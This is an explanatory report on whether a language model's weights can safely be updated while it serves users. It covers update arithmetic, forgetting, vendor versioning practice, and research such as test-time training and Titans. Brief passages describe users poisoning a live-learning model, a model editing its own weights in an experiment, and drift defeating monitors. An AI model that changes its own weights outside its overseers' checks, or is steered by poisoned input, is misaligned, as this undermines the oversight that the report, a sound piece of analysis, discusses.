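# Whether a neural network's weights can safely be updated while it is in use

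## What it means to update a network while it is in use

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude have billions of them. Developers set the weights by training the network, which means running it on examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. In nearly all products, this adjustment stops at release. People then use a frozen model, whose weights stay the same until the next release, whatever users type.

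A runtime update is a change to a model's weights while the model is serving users. Its appeal is that the model can keep learning after its initial training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a frozen coding assistant, which will repeat a mistake on the same codebase however often a programmer corrects it, and whose weights hold nothing about a software library that appeared after its training ended. But a change to the weights can make a model worse as easily as better, and in ordinary use there is often no sign of which has happened.

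There are roughly four views on how a network's weights should be handled while it is in use. The first is that developers should keep the weights fixed after release. The second is that the model can learn from incoming data alone, with no further guidance. The third is that it should learn from the results of its use, such as whether people kept what it produced. The fourth is that it should learn only what a gate lets through, where a gate is a mechanism that controls whether, where and how strongly an experience may change the weights. Understanding these views requires some technical background that a newcomer will not have.

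### The arithmetic of one step

A single weight is enough to show how an update works. Suppose a program predicts taxi fares by multiplying the length of a trip in kilometres by one number, *w*, which currently stands at 2. For a trip of 2 km it predicts 4 euros. The driver charges 6. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction was, and a common choice for a problem like this is the squared error: (4 − 6)² = 4. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* changes. For this loss it equals 2 × distance × (prediction − fare), which comes to 2 × 2 × (4 − 6) = −8. The minus sign means that raising *w* would lower the loss. The rule for the update is:

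new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the developer picks to keep the steps short. At 0.05, the new weight is 2 − 0.05 × (−8) = 2.4. The program now predicts 4.80 euros, and the loss has fallen from 4 to 1.44. Repeating the step on the same trip gradually moves *w* toward 3. Training a language model applies the same rule to billions of weights at once, each with its own gradient.

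Without the fare, the program still has the distance and its own prediction, but it cannot compute the gradient, because the formula includes the fare. Guessing the fare is not safe, because the input alone does not determine even the direction of the step. If the driver had charged 3 euros, the gradient would have been 2 × 2 × (4 − 3) = +4, and the same rule would have lowered *w* to 1.8.

If the program used its own prediction as the fare, the error and the gradient would both be zero, and *w* would not change. An answer that the model produces itself and then treats as correct for learning is called a pseudo-label. Methods that rely on pseudo-labels typically avoid this problem by altering the answer first, for instance by rounding 70 per cent confidence up to certainty. The weights then change, but whether they move in the right direction depends on whether the original answer was right.

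The training signal is the information that determines which changes to the weights count as improvements. The signal can be a label, which is a target supplied from outside. Labels are the most informative kind of signal, but they are often the hardest to get while the network is in use. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning* points out that a label may arrive well after its input, so an experiment that supplies the label immediately gives the learner information it would not yet have in practice.

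A reward is a score for something the model did. If a programmer deletes code that the model wrote, the deletion can count as a low score, but it does not show what the model should have written. Training on rewards therefore works by trial and error, making high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The data can also supply the signal by itself. Language models get most of their early training by predicting the next word of existing text. Suppose the sentence is "She locked the door", and the model, given the first three words, assigns "door" a probability of 0.25. The standard loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5, it would be 0.69. Because the text already contains the answer, no person has to label anything, so this signal is abundant and looks promising for learning during use. But the loss measures how well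 the model predicts the text, even when the text is wrong, so a user who types the same falsehood ten times supplies ten usable training examples.

### Before release and during use

Language models are usually developed in a fixed order, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The developer trains the model, stops changing it, tests how capable and how dangerous it is, and puts it into service. Months later, the developer gathers feedback and repeats the process with a successor. Runtime updating merges the first step with the last, so the model is trained while it is in use. The update rule can be exactly the same in both settings, but the conditions around it differ in four ways that matter for the rest of this report.

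Before release, the developer chooses the training data and can filter it, balance it and discard parts of it. If the network is updated during use, the data is whatever people type, and some of those people will try to manipulate the model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says that if every piece of user feedback updated a model, bad actors could easily make it racist, and with enough updates even well-meaning users would probably erase its original training.

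Updating a network while it is in use also requires a source of training signal. A developer can pay people to write labels, or build automatic graders for mathematics and code. A person who asks a chatbot a question usually reads the answer and leaves, either because it helped or because they gave up. Coding assistants get better feedback because their users accept, reject or correct suggestions as part of their work. Other uses, such as medical advice, lack this feedback, and the outcome may come weeks later, outside the conversation.

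Training runs often go wrong, so developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. They keep the versions that test better and discard those that test worse. This selection accounts for a good deal of what looks like successful learning in a released model, because users never see the failures. In the simplest form of runtime updating, each change overwrites the last and becomes the starting point for the next. The result is drift, an accumulation of changes that no one chose or checked.

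The remaining difference is that runtime updates put new weights into use before anyone has tested them. A frozen model keeps the weights that were tested, so its test results stay valid until the next release.

The mathematics doesn't require any of these differences. An engineer could save checkpoints of a model that learns during use, test each one, and filter what users type before it reaches the update rule. Each precaution makes the process more like the ordinary release cycle and sacrifices some of the speed that made runtime updating attractive.

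### Kinds of runtime update

Much of the disagreement about runtime updates comes from people having different kinds of update in mind. Updates differ in how long they last, whom they affect and how much of the network they change.

An episodic update lasts for one input or one session, after which the system restores the original weights. Some forms of test-time training, which takes gradient steps on the input or on data derived from it at the time of use, work this way. A persistent update remains in place, and later updates build on it. A bad episodic update spoils only one answer or session, while a bad persistent update also affects how the model processes later inputs. If the model is learning from its own answers, it can reinforce the error. In the extreme case, called collapse, it gives a few confident answers regardless of the input.

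An update can be private to one user or shared by all. Sharing makes runtime learning commercially interesting because one customer's correction helps the rest, but one customer's error or malice can also harm them. Private updates limit the damage to one user, but a provider cannot easily store a separate copy of a huge model for every customer.

The usual solution is to train only a small added part of the network. A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of extra weights, whose effect is added to that of the originals. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which has a million weights, an adapter of rank 8 needs two narrow tables of 8,000 numbers each. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. Transformer compares the memory one adapter needs to that of a short phone video, which makes it feasible to keep one for each customer.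 The same article doubts that any number of adapters could make a model expert in an unrelated subject.

These choices can be made in any combination. An episodic, private update to a small adapter and a persistent, shared update to all the weights are both runtime updates, but we can infer very little about the safety of the second from evidence that the first is harmless.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

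A language model's answers depend on its weights and its context, the text available to it when it answers. Adding a new fact to the context changes the model's behaviour but not its weights. Chatbots can therefore learn during use without weight updates, as ChatGPT does when it remembers a user's name.

Three common techniques work this way. Long context makes room for more text, and Transformer reports that several companies offer one to two million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Retrieval searches a collection of documents, or the web, and places what it finds in the context. Memory features keep notes between conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a version of ChatGPT's memory in which a background process reviews past chats and writes memories that later conversations can use. It revises them over time, so "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes a note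 about a past trip. Users can read a summary of these memories and correct it.

A system can improve by using information in its context, without any change to its weights. Some writers count well-kept notes as a form of continual learning, which means learning from a stream of new experience while keeping what was learned before. Reported results on continual learning can therefore mislead, because they may not involve weight updates. AI Engineer notes that the first version of a test called Continual Learning Bench compared saved conversations, retrieved memories and notepads, and included no method that changed weights.

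Mistakes are easier to find and undo in a collection of documents that a model retrieves from than in its weights. If retrieval brings up a harmful document, the operator can delete it. If an update has spread a harmful pattern across the weights, nobody has a reliable way to remove it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. An operator who kept an earlier checkpoint can go back to it, but that discards everything useful the model has learned since.

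### Forgetting, and what it costs to prevent it

Suppose the taxi program has learned *w* = 3 in a city where a 2 km trip costs 6 euros. If it keeps learning in a city where the same trip costs 4 euros, the weight falls to 2, and the program again predicts 4 euros for the 6-euro trip in the old city. The loss was calculated only on the new trips, so it included no penalty for errors on the old ones. Catastrophic forgetting is this effect on a larger scale, where a network loses earlier skills because training changes its weights to fit new data.

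A large network has plenty of room for two cities, unlike a single weight, but the spare room helps only if updates use it, and by default they may not. AI Engineer describes a 1989 experiment in which a small network learned the addition facts involving the number one and then those involving two. Learning the second set severely disrupted the network's answers to the first. This happened because the two sets shared connections, even though the facts were compatible and the first set was still true.

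Engineers can protect a network's old skills, but this limits how well it learns new ones. If the taxi program's loss includes a penalty for moving away from 3, say 4 × (*w* − 3)², the total is lowest at *w* = 2.5, where the program predicts 5 euros in both cities and is wrong by a euro in each. Researchers call the protection of established behaviour stability and the capacity to acquire something new plasticity. A network with many weights can balance the two better than the taxi program can, because some weights matter less to the old skill than others. Elastic Weight Consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2016, estimates how important each weight was to earlier tasks and penalises changes to it accordingly. AI Engineer gives an example with two weights that start at 0 and that the new data would pull to 1. If their importances are 1 and 4, the best compromise puts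 them at 0.5 and 0.2. The method considers each weight separately, so it misses interactions between weights, and it does not guarantee that the old behaviour itself survives.

The other standard remedy is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new. In simulations from 1995, this reduced the interference but slowed learning. It also requires a store of suitable old examples, which a developer normally has but a program running on a customer's device may not.

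Forgetting an old answer is sometimes useful. If the first city changes its tariff, the program should stop giving the old fare. Telling useful forgetting from harmful forgetting requires knowing whether the old answer is still correct, and that again requires a training signal.

### Practice in late 2026

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each Claude model ID refers to one fixed snapshot. The company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing ID, and an updated version gets a new ID. The software around the model can change, including the safety classifiers and the logic that picks words from the model's probabilities, and this occasionally produces small differences in behaviour. A customer who notices that a model has begun to answer differently therefore cannot conclude that its weights have changed.

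OpenAI's practice is similar. Its *Changelog* (2026) lists models as dated releases, the latest major ones being GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. But it also lists a name, "chat-latest", that points to whatever model ChatGPT's subscribers currently get. OpenAI moved that pointer to a new snapshot on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November, so someone who uses the name will get different weights over the year. Each change replaces one finished model with another, and the changes are weeks apart. Willison (2025) reproduces a June 2025 remark by Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, who wrote that the company never silently changes the models it sells to developers and explicitly excepted an earlier pointer of this kind, "chatgpt-4o-latest".

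User feedback does reach the weights eventually. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company will use people's chats to improve its models if they allow it. OpenAI may also use chats and saved memories this way when the relevant setting is on. The feedback arrives in a later release, such as GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI (2026) presented as a response to users' comments on tone, relevance and conversational flow.

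No widely used language model appears to have weights that change persistently while people use it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation describes no such model, and in January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models and was probably some way off. The evidence is thinner for Google, Meta and xAI than for Anthropic and OpenAI, and a developer could in principle run such a system without announcing it. Transformer describes social media feeds, which adjust to people's interests in real time, as "kind of" an existing example. The qualification is warranted because a ranking model with frozen weights would also adjust if it had an up-to-date record of someone's clicks.

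The nearest exception is Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that begins with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, computes an adjustment to all the model's weights, tests the new checkpoint, and releases it if it shows no significant regression. Composer gets its data and training signal from use, as a runtime learner does, but as with an ordinary release, Cursor tests each version before users receive it and can discard a bad one. Each checkpoint's weights stay fixed while it is in use. The process is therefore very fast retraining, and its changes persist and reach everyone who gets the model. A five-hour cycle leaves little time for anyone outside the company to run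 tests.

Other firms sell the same idea as a service. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a startup, automatically retrains its customers' open models on feedback from their applications, and that its founders insist on keeping people in control of the process.

Research has gone further than the products. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November experiment in which a freely downloadable model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, with training tools switched off. A runtime update therefore need not be a gradient step. Across the eight reported sessions of the second of two protocols, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. The newspaper found no independent replication, and every session started from the original weights, so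 the gains did not accumulate. The model also still needed a training signal, which the researchers provided as graded answers to practice problems.

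## The case for keeping weights fixed after release

The main argument for fixed weights is that changing a trained network's weights without knowing which direction is an improvement will, on average, do harm. Training moves the weights to a setting where the loss on the training data is low, and most nearby settings are worse or at best no better. On this view, a network can still learn after release, but only with a training signal, which ordinary use seldom provides.

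### Why a blind change does harm on average

The taxi program shows the effect with a single weight. Suppose it has learned *w* = 3, so it correctly predicts 6 euros for a 2 km trip and its loss is zero. If *w* changes to 3.1 or 2.9, the program predicts 6.20 or 5.80 euros, and the squared error is 0.04 in both cases. Moving the weight twice as far raises the loss four times as much. How fast the loss rises depends on its curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight moves. Here the curvature is 8, and the rise is half the curvature times the square of the move: ½ × 8 × 0.1² = 0.04.

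In a larger network, a small change is a list of numbers *d*, one for each weight, and the curvature is a table *H* with a row and a column for each weight. The diagonal entries of *H* give the curvature of each weight alone, and the other entries describe how pairs of weights interact. At a low point the gradient is zero, so if the loss there is *L*, the loss after a small change is approximately:

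L + ½ dᵀHd

Now suppose the change is pure noise, so that each weight moves independently, up as often as down, with variance *s*². The interaction terms are positive as often as negative and average out. The diagonal terms do not, because they contain squares. One step therefore raises the expected loss by ½ *s*² tr(*H*), where tr(*H*), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Later steps partly cancel earlier ones, but their variances add up, so after *T* steps:

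expected rise in loss = ½ T s² tr(H)

With a trace of 1,000 and *s* = 0.001, the loss rises by 0.0005 per step, which is too small to notice. After 1,000 steps, it has risen by 0.5. For a language model with the standard next-word loss, that means the probability it gives to the correct word has typically fallen by about 40 per cent, for instance from 0.25 to 0.15.

A blind change to the weights can raise the expected loss even if the network is not exactly at the lowest point. Raman and O'Leary (2021), in *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change*, derive the same result for brains, with synapses in place of weights. On a slope, a blind change is as likely to go uphill as downhill, so the effect of the slope cancels on average and only the effect of curvature remains. The expected loss rises wherever the trace, which measures average curvature, is positive.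 *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of x² − y², where the upward curve in one direction offsets the downward curve in the other. The trace is zero, so a blind step leaves the loss unchanged on average, although a step in the right direction would still lower it.

### Errors that point the same way

If every step repeats the same mistake, the errors don't cancel, so after *T* steps the weights have moved *T* times as far as after one. The formula squares this distance, so the harm is *T*² times as large. If one step raises the loss by 0.0005, as before, the loss has risen by 0.5 after about 32 steps instead of 1,000.

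A small error that recurs in every update eventually does more harm than random noise. Suppose each update is mostly noise, with a consistent error a tenth as large. At first the consistent error does a hundredth as much harm as the noise. After 100 updates the two do equal harm, and after 1,000 the consistent error does ten times as much. Live learning has many sources of consistent error. Thousands of users may share a misconception, and a model that learns from its own answers reinforces its own mistakes, which can end in collapse.

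The loss also curves more sharply in some directions than in others. A network might have a million weights, a trace of 1,000, and one direction with a curvature of 100. A random step with *s* = 0.001 would have a total length of about 1, spread over all the weights, and would raise the loss by 0.0005. By the same formula, a step of that length along the high-curvature direction would raise the loss by 50, or 100,000 times as much.

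In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of several language models in random directions and measured the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The scores barely changed until the weights had moved a certain distance, then collapsed. For one model with 7 billion weights, they concluded with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of random directions leave its safety score intact at a noise level of 0.01. When they searched for the worst direction instead, even the smallest move they tried destroyed the model's abilities.

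The flat stretch is a reason to doubt that blind changes matter much in practice, but the tests counted only right and wrong answers, and a model can become less confident for some time before an answer flips. When Chen and colleagues used measures based on the model's probabilities, those measures changed smoothly, with no flat stretch. A developer who watched only test scores could therefore miss the damage until the weights were near the end of the flat stretch.

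### What a test adds

Random steps can produce learning if something selects among them. Suppose the taxi program starts again at *w* = 2, in the city where the right value is 3, and changes *w* by 0.1 up or down at random. After 20 steps, *w* will typically be about 0.45 from where it started, and it is as likely to have moved away from 3 as toward it. Now suppose the program undoes any step that doesn't reduce the error on a trip whose fare is known. It will keep every upward step and undo every downward one, so it will reach 3 in about 20 attempts. After that, it will undo every step, and the weight will stay at 3.

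The simplest form of hill climbing changes a network's weights blindly and keeps only the changes that raise its score on a test. All the improvement comes from the test, which is missing during ordinary use because people's questions arrive without answers to score against. An operator could run a fixed exam after every update and undo any update that lowered the score. This would protect the skills the exam covers, but it couldn't show whether the model had learned anything correct from the new experience.

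In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made up to 5,000 copies of a language model and added different random noise to all the weights of each. They scored the copies on a small set of problems, kept the best 50 and let them vote on new problems. The results mostly matched or beat standard training methods given the same amount of computation. Copies that gained most on one task tended to lose on others. The method failed on very small models and on models without prior training.

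They found that most of the random changes raised accuracy on some tasks, which counts against the derivation. This is possible because pretraining minimises the loss over a large mixture of text, and a low point for the mixture need not be a low point for any single task. Some of the gains were superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, 19.0 per cent of the answers became correct only because the altered copies put them in the required format, while 12.3 per cent became correct after the model had previously got the problem wrong.

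Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains from altering a model's weights, then showed that the weights did not need to change. They repeated the procedure with a frozen model, creating each variant by adding a fixed random preference for some words over others to the model's output scores. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, while altering the weights under the same conditions brought it to 74.7. In a larger comparison, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Selecting the best variants was not always necessary. On strong models, a majority vote over ordinary varied answers often did about as well, but on weaker ones it mattered which variants were included in the vote.

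A short test of many candidates can also mislead. If 300 models each guessed at random on 32 yes-or-no questions, the best would probably get about 24 right, or 75 per cent. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) guards against this by scoring 300 altered copies of a model at each noise level on 32 problems, then retesting the best 20 on 64 different problems. For some models, no altered copy qualified as an improvement.

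In the corresponding experiment on living cells, called mutation accumulation, biologists repeatedly pick one individual at random to found the next population. *Warmer temperatures enhance beneficial mutation effects* explains that this weakens natural selection so much that nearly any nonlethal mutation can spread. Most mutations are harmful, so the populations should become less fit in the long run, although a short experiment can produce a gain by chance.

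In *Mutation accumulation in Tetrahymena*, researchers propagated 20 lines of a single-celled organism by picking one cell from each every 48 hours. After 16 rounds all 20 lines were extinct, but a related species lost only two of its 20 lines. *Genome instability footprint under rapamycin and hydroxyurea treatments* compares random transfers with selection. Cells that evolved under hydroxyurea through random single-cell transfers took longer to double, 2.42 hours instead of 2.06. When the same lineages evolved in large populations, where faster-growing cells could outcompete the rest, adapted clones doubled in 1.91 hours. Under rapamycin, random transfers caused no loss of growth. Change without selection is therefore likely to do harm, but how likely depends on the organism, and presumably on the network too.

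### Networks and brains that keep changing

The derivation treats updates as noise, but a network that learns continuously usually follows a rule that also corrects errors. After such a network has mastered its task, its performance holds steady, but its representations, the patterns of internal activity that stand for particular inputs, slowly change. Researchers call this representational drift.

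Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, simulated representational drift in several small networks. One had 50 inputs and 30 outputs and learned without labels, by a rule that finds the directions in which the data vary most. It learned to represent the 30 strong directions in the data and ignore the 20 weaker ones. Pashakhanloo then kept updating the weights, at a learning rate of 0.025, long after the network had settled.

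The network kept picking out the right 30 directions, but its response to any given input gradually changed into a different pattern. The part of the data that the network ignored caused this drift. An input that mixed relevant and irrelevant components pushed the weights slightly off their solution, and the learning rule brought them back to a slightly different one. Drift was faster when the ignored part varied more or had more dimensions. According to Pashakhanloo's formula for this network, increasing the number of ignored dimensions from 20 to 50 makes drift 2.5 times as fast if they all vary equally, and halving the learning rate makes it one-eighth as fast.

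This result weakens the case for fixed weights because it shows that weights can change without harming performance. Many settings of the weights can perform a task equally well, and a network can move among them freely because the curvature of the loss along that path is zero. But the network in this result had a rule that kept pulling it back to a good solution, and its data always came from the same source. Even when performance is stable, drift would gradually stop a monitoring tool from working if the tool was built to read the old activity patterns.

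Brains are neural networks that keep changing while in use. Neurons in the mouse cortex change what they respond to over days and weeks even when behaviour is stable, according to *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*. Raman and O'Leary reviewed experiments on synapses and found that more than half of the ongoing change typically continues when researchers block neural activity or the known pathways of learning. They assume that the brain keeps its memories by constantly correcting the damage from random changes, and calculate that the corrections work best when they are no larger than those changes. On this account, the brain can tolerate random changes because it also has a signal to guide repairs.

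However, drift in the brain may not be just noise. The mice in *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* showed as much drift after a week away from a task as after a week of daily sessions, so practice did not cause it. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) sharply reduced drift in one part of the mouse hippocampus by inhibiting cells that feed into it. If other circuits regulate drift, it may have a function, which would make the brain a poor analogy for random updates to a language model.

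### When the world has moved

The derivation measures harm against the data the network learned from, so it applies only while the world still resembles that data. Suppose the fare in the taxi program's city rises from 3 to 3.50 euros per kilometre. The frozen program is now wrong by a euro on every 2 km trip, and its loss is 1. Any update that sets the weight between 3 and 4 would be better than no update. In general, an update helps if it brings the weights closer to their new best setting. A noisy update may therefore be worse than none after a small shift, but even a crude one helps after a large shift.

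When the world changes, the network has something new to learn, but it still needs a training signal to learn it. Updates made without that signal remain harmful on average, because where the error slopes, they raise it as often as they lower it. When fares change, for example, someone still has to give the program the new ones.

### Memory outside the weights

Defenders of fixed weights would handle the new fares more simply, by writing them down where the model can read them. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to the way people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, rely on diaries and notebooks. It describes retrieval, stored memories of past chats, and files of project instructions that a coding agent reads at the start of every session. When an agent runs out of context, compaction condenses hours of work into a few thousand tokens, keeping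 the main decisions and unfinished tasks. Context-Folding trains the model to handle a subtask separately and keep only a summary, which reduces the active context to about a tenth of its size.

The essay sets out an argument that such aids may be enough. Just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, an AI system may not need to learn the way brains do. The argument is persuasive for facts, because a model that reads the new tariff can use it at once, with no risk to anything else it has learned.

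The essay is more doubtful about skills. Context is limited, and finding the right passage among millions of tokens is hard. Learning from context probably recombines concepts the model already has rather than building new ones. In one experiment the essay describes, a model had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in its context. It largely lost the first once material on the second was added. A version in which some weights changed during use nearly recovered its original performance on the first language. New text in the context does not overwrite earlier text, but this result suggests that it can still interfere with how well a model uses the earlier text.

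Benchmarks have so far done little to settle the question. The first version of Continual Learning Bench covered only outside memory, as AI Engineer notes, so it can show whether a notepad works better than retrieval, but not whether either can replace a change to the weights. Dufour and colleagues measured in 2026 how much a frozen model can gain from changes around it, but their result concerns better use of existing skills, not memory of new experience.

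### Byrnes's objection and the replies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that outside memory is no substitute for what he calls real continual learning. His examples are the human brain and AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Such learners can start with almost nothing and become experts by building on what they have already learned, and they work out things that nobody has shown them. He argues that no set of notepads could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old grows into a world expert, and that no amount of context could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

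As a test case, Byrnes considers a frozen language model whose context contains a textbook for a wholly new science, unlike anything in its training data. He is confident that the model could not understand the field, criticise it and build on it. If he is right, a group of frozen models sealed off for the equivalent of a century would not found new sciences, however good their notes were.

The technical part of Byrnes's argument concerns models that learn by imitation. Suppose a language model is trained to imitate another program as that program learns a video game over a million weight updates, and engineers then freeze the language model's weights. To continue the other program's progress, the language model would have to reproduce the effect of further updates using only its temporary internal activity. Byrnes accepts that a frozen network can mimic a few updates this way, but thinks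 there is no hope of it mimicking millions. He doesn't conclude that language models are unintelligent or that they cannot lead to superintelligence.

One commenter asked about an agent that stores facts, such as a user's favourite colour, in a database and looks them up later. Byrnes replied that he did not mean this kind of learning, and that he had no opinion on whether to call it continual learning. The commenter objected that Byrnes's definition was somewhat arbitrary, since such a database could come to hold the knowledge of a thousand unwritten textbooks. The main question is whether a frozen model could use such a database, and neither side gave measurements.

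Another commenter pointed out that today's language models also learn from rewards, so an argument about imitation does not cover them. Byrnes conceded that he had been imprecise and made the broader claim that no kind of earlier training can teach a frozen model to reproduce a long learning process. Others doubted that AI needs real continual learning to surpass people. For example, developers could have a model do one task, write notes and use them in a second task, then reward it for success on both. This would train the model to take useful notes, which would stay outside the weights.

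Several replies proposed moving knowledge from the context into the weights. A model could learn something new from its context, generate examples of it, and train on them. Byrnes answered that the learning in such a system would come from the code that keeps training the weights, not from imitation. Another commenter cited work by the company Sakana, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a low-rank adapter for it. Byrnes called the ideas cool but did not think they were real continual learning in his sense. He also doubts that a closed group of language models could develop new concepts and train them into itself. When a commenter cited a recent system's progress in mathematics, he noted that the system used software to check each proof. That software served the same purpose as the known fare in the hill-climbing example.

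The reply most useful to defenders of fixed weights was that a learning method that gave a model new abilities could also produce frozen snapshots with those abilities. A developer can therefore accept Byrnes's whole argument and still keep the weights fixed between releases, because years of weight change can take place in training, where the developer can test the results and discard failures. The drawback is that a model used for months at one company will not have its weights updated from that work until the next release, and perhaps not even then if the release serves everyone.

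## The case that incoming data is enough to learn from

One argument against fixing the weights is that the incoming data already contains a training signal. The case for fixed weights depends on the claim that ordinary use seldom provides one. A language model can learn by predicting the next word of a text. Similarly, a program can predict a camera's next frame or a thermometer's next reading, or hide part of a still image and predict the hidden part. In each case it can compute the loss and its gradient at once, without anyone labelling the data. Even without the driver, the taxi program could have learned to predict the length of the next trip, though not the fare.

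Each update of this kind lowers a loss that the program can measure. People disagree about whether lowering that loss makes the model more useful and whether the benefit lasts.

### Learning from a text while reading it

The oldest version of this idea for language models is dynamic evaluation, which *Mind the Gap* (2021) traces to work by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues in 2010. Ben Krause and colleagues developed it further in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017). The text is divided into segments. The model predicts a segment, is scored on that prediction, takes a gradient step on the segment, and then predicts the next one with the updated weights. Because each segment is scored before the update on it, the model cannot improve its score on a segment by training on it first.

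The method relies on repetition within a text. A novel keeps using the same names, and a recording of speech generally stays in one voice. After a few updates, the model assigns higher probabilities to recurring patterns. Krause and colleagues reported that this worked better than earlier ways of adapting a model to recent text. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019), they applied it to transformers, a newer type of network, on three collections of text.

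Even this simple method depended on data from outside the stream. The 2019 experiments used separate validation text to choose settings such as the learning rate before the test. *Mind the Gap* took several gradient steps on each document and tuned the number of steps in the same way. It left open how to choose a learning rate that balances fast adaptation against stability without knowing the coming period, as anyone running a live model must.

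### Training a model to benefit from its updates

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) identifies a mismatch in dynamic evaluation, which updates a model's weights during use even though the model was trained to predict well with its weights fixed. The paper's method, TTT-E2E, trains the starting weights so that the model predicts well after the updates.

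Tandon and colleagues built their model on the Transformer, the design behind most language models. A Transformer is a stack of blocks, each consisting mainly of an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention layer draws on earlier tokens, and the MLP then processes the result, using weights that hold much of what the model learned in training. Full attention draws on every earlier token, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. Tandon and colleagues limited attention to the last 8,000 tokens and used weight updates to carry information from further back.

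In an inner loop, the model reads 1,000 tokens, predicting each from the ones before, then takes one gradient step on the average loss and reads the next 1,000 with the new weights. A text of 128,000 tokens produces about 128 updates. Only MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks change, and each of these blocks also has a second MLP that stays frozen to preserve what the model learned in its original training.

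The outer loop runs before release. For each training text, the program runs the whole inner loop, including its weight updates, and records the average loss along the way. It then calculates how changing the starting weights would have altered that loss, and adjusts them to reduce it. This requires taking a gradient through the inner loop's own gradient steps, which slows training. On texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the training, the current implementation takes 3.4 times as long as ordinary training.

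A small experiment by Tandon and colleagues shows how much the outer loop matters. They removed attention from a Transformer, so it could predict each token only from the one before. Dynamic evaluation improved this network only slightly. When the starting weights came from the outer loop, the same kind of update made it almost as good as a network with full attention.

The largest model had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. Tandon and colleagues tested it on book passages that were not in its training data, against a Transformer with full attention and several designs that need less computation. TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and at 128,000 it processed the text 2.7 times as fast. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two of the designs that need less computation, did relatively worse as the texts grew longer.

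The gain in prediction was small. For models with 760 million weights, the loss on texts of 8,000 tokens was 2.827 with full attention and 2.805 with the updated architecture. The same architecture without the updates scored 2.825, so nearly all the gain came from updating. A reduction of 0.02 means the model gives the correct token a probability about 2 per cent higher, for instance 0.255 instead of 0.25.

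The 3-billion-weight model gained much of its advantage over full attention early in the text, including some in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because their weights need to suit only the next stretch of text before later updates replace them, whereas ordinary weights have to suit everything that might follow. If so, some of the benefit comes from preparing the model for updates, and an operator who simply switched on updating in an existing model would not get that part.

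The updates also lose details that don't help to predict the rest of the text, such as a random string. In a standard test, the model has to find a short string hidden in a long, unrelated text. At 128,000 tokens, a model with full attention found the string 99 per cent of the time, and TTT-E2E found it 6 per cent of the time. A model with the same limited attention as TTT-E2E but no updates found it 7 per cent of the time.

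### Memories that change as the model reads

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, put the changing weights in a separate part of the network. This memory is a small network *M* inside the larger one. For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key *k* and a value *v*, and the memory learns to produce the value when it receives the key. Its loss is the squared distance between what it produces and the right value:

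‖M(k) − v‖²

The gradient of this loss is large when the memory's output is far from the value, so Behrouz and colleagues use it as a measure of surprise. They also carry over some of the surprise from earlier tokens, and let old contents fade:

S = η × previous S − θ × gradient

new M = (1 − α) × old M + S

Here θ is the learning rate, η sets how much earlier surprise carries over (a technique called momentum), and α sets how much of its old contents the memory forgets, from none at α = 0 to all at α = 1.

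Suppose the memory is a single weight, *m*, that starts at 0, and a token arrives with key 1 and value 3. The loss is (0 − 3)² = 9 and the gradient is −6. With θ = 0.1, *S* is 0.6, and *m* rises to 0.6. If the same key and value arrive again, the gradient is −4.8. With η = 0.5 and α = 0.1, *S* is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 0.78, and *m* becomes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.78 = 1.32. If the memory already predicts the third token exactly, the gradient is zero, but *S* is still 0.39, so *m* rises to about 1.58. Behrouz and colleagues wanted this effect because people often remember what followed a surprising event as well as the event itself.

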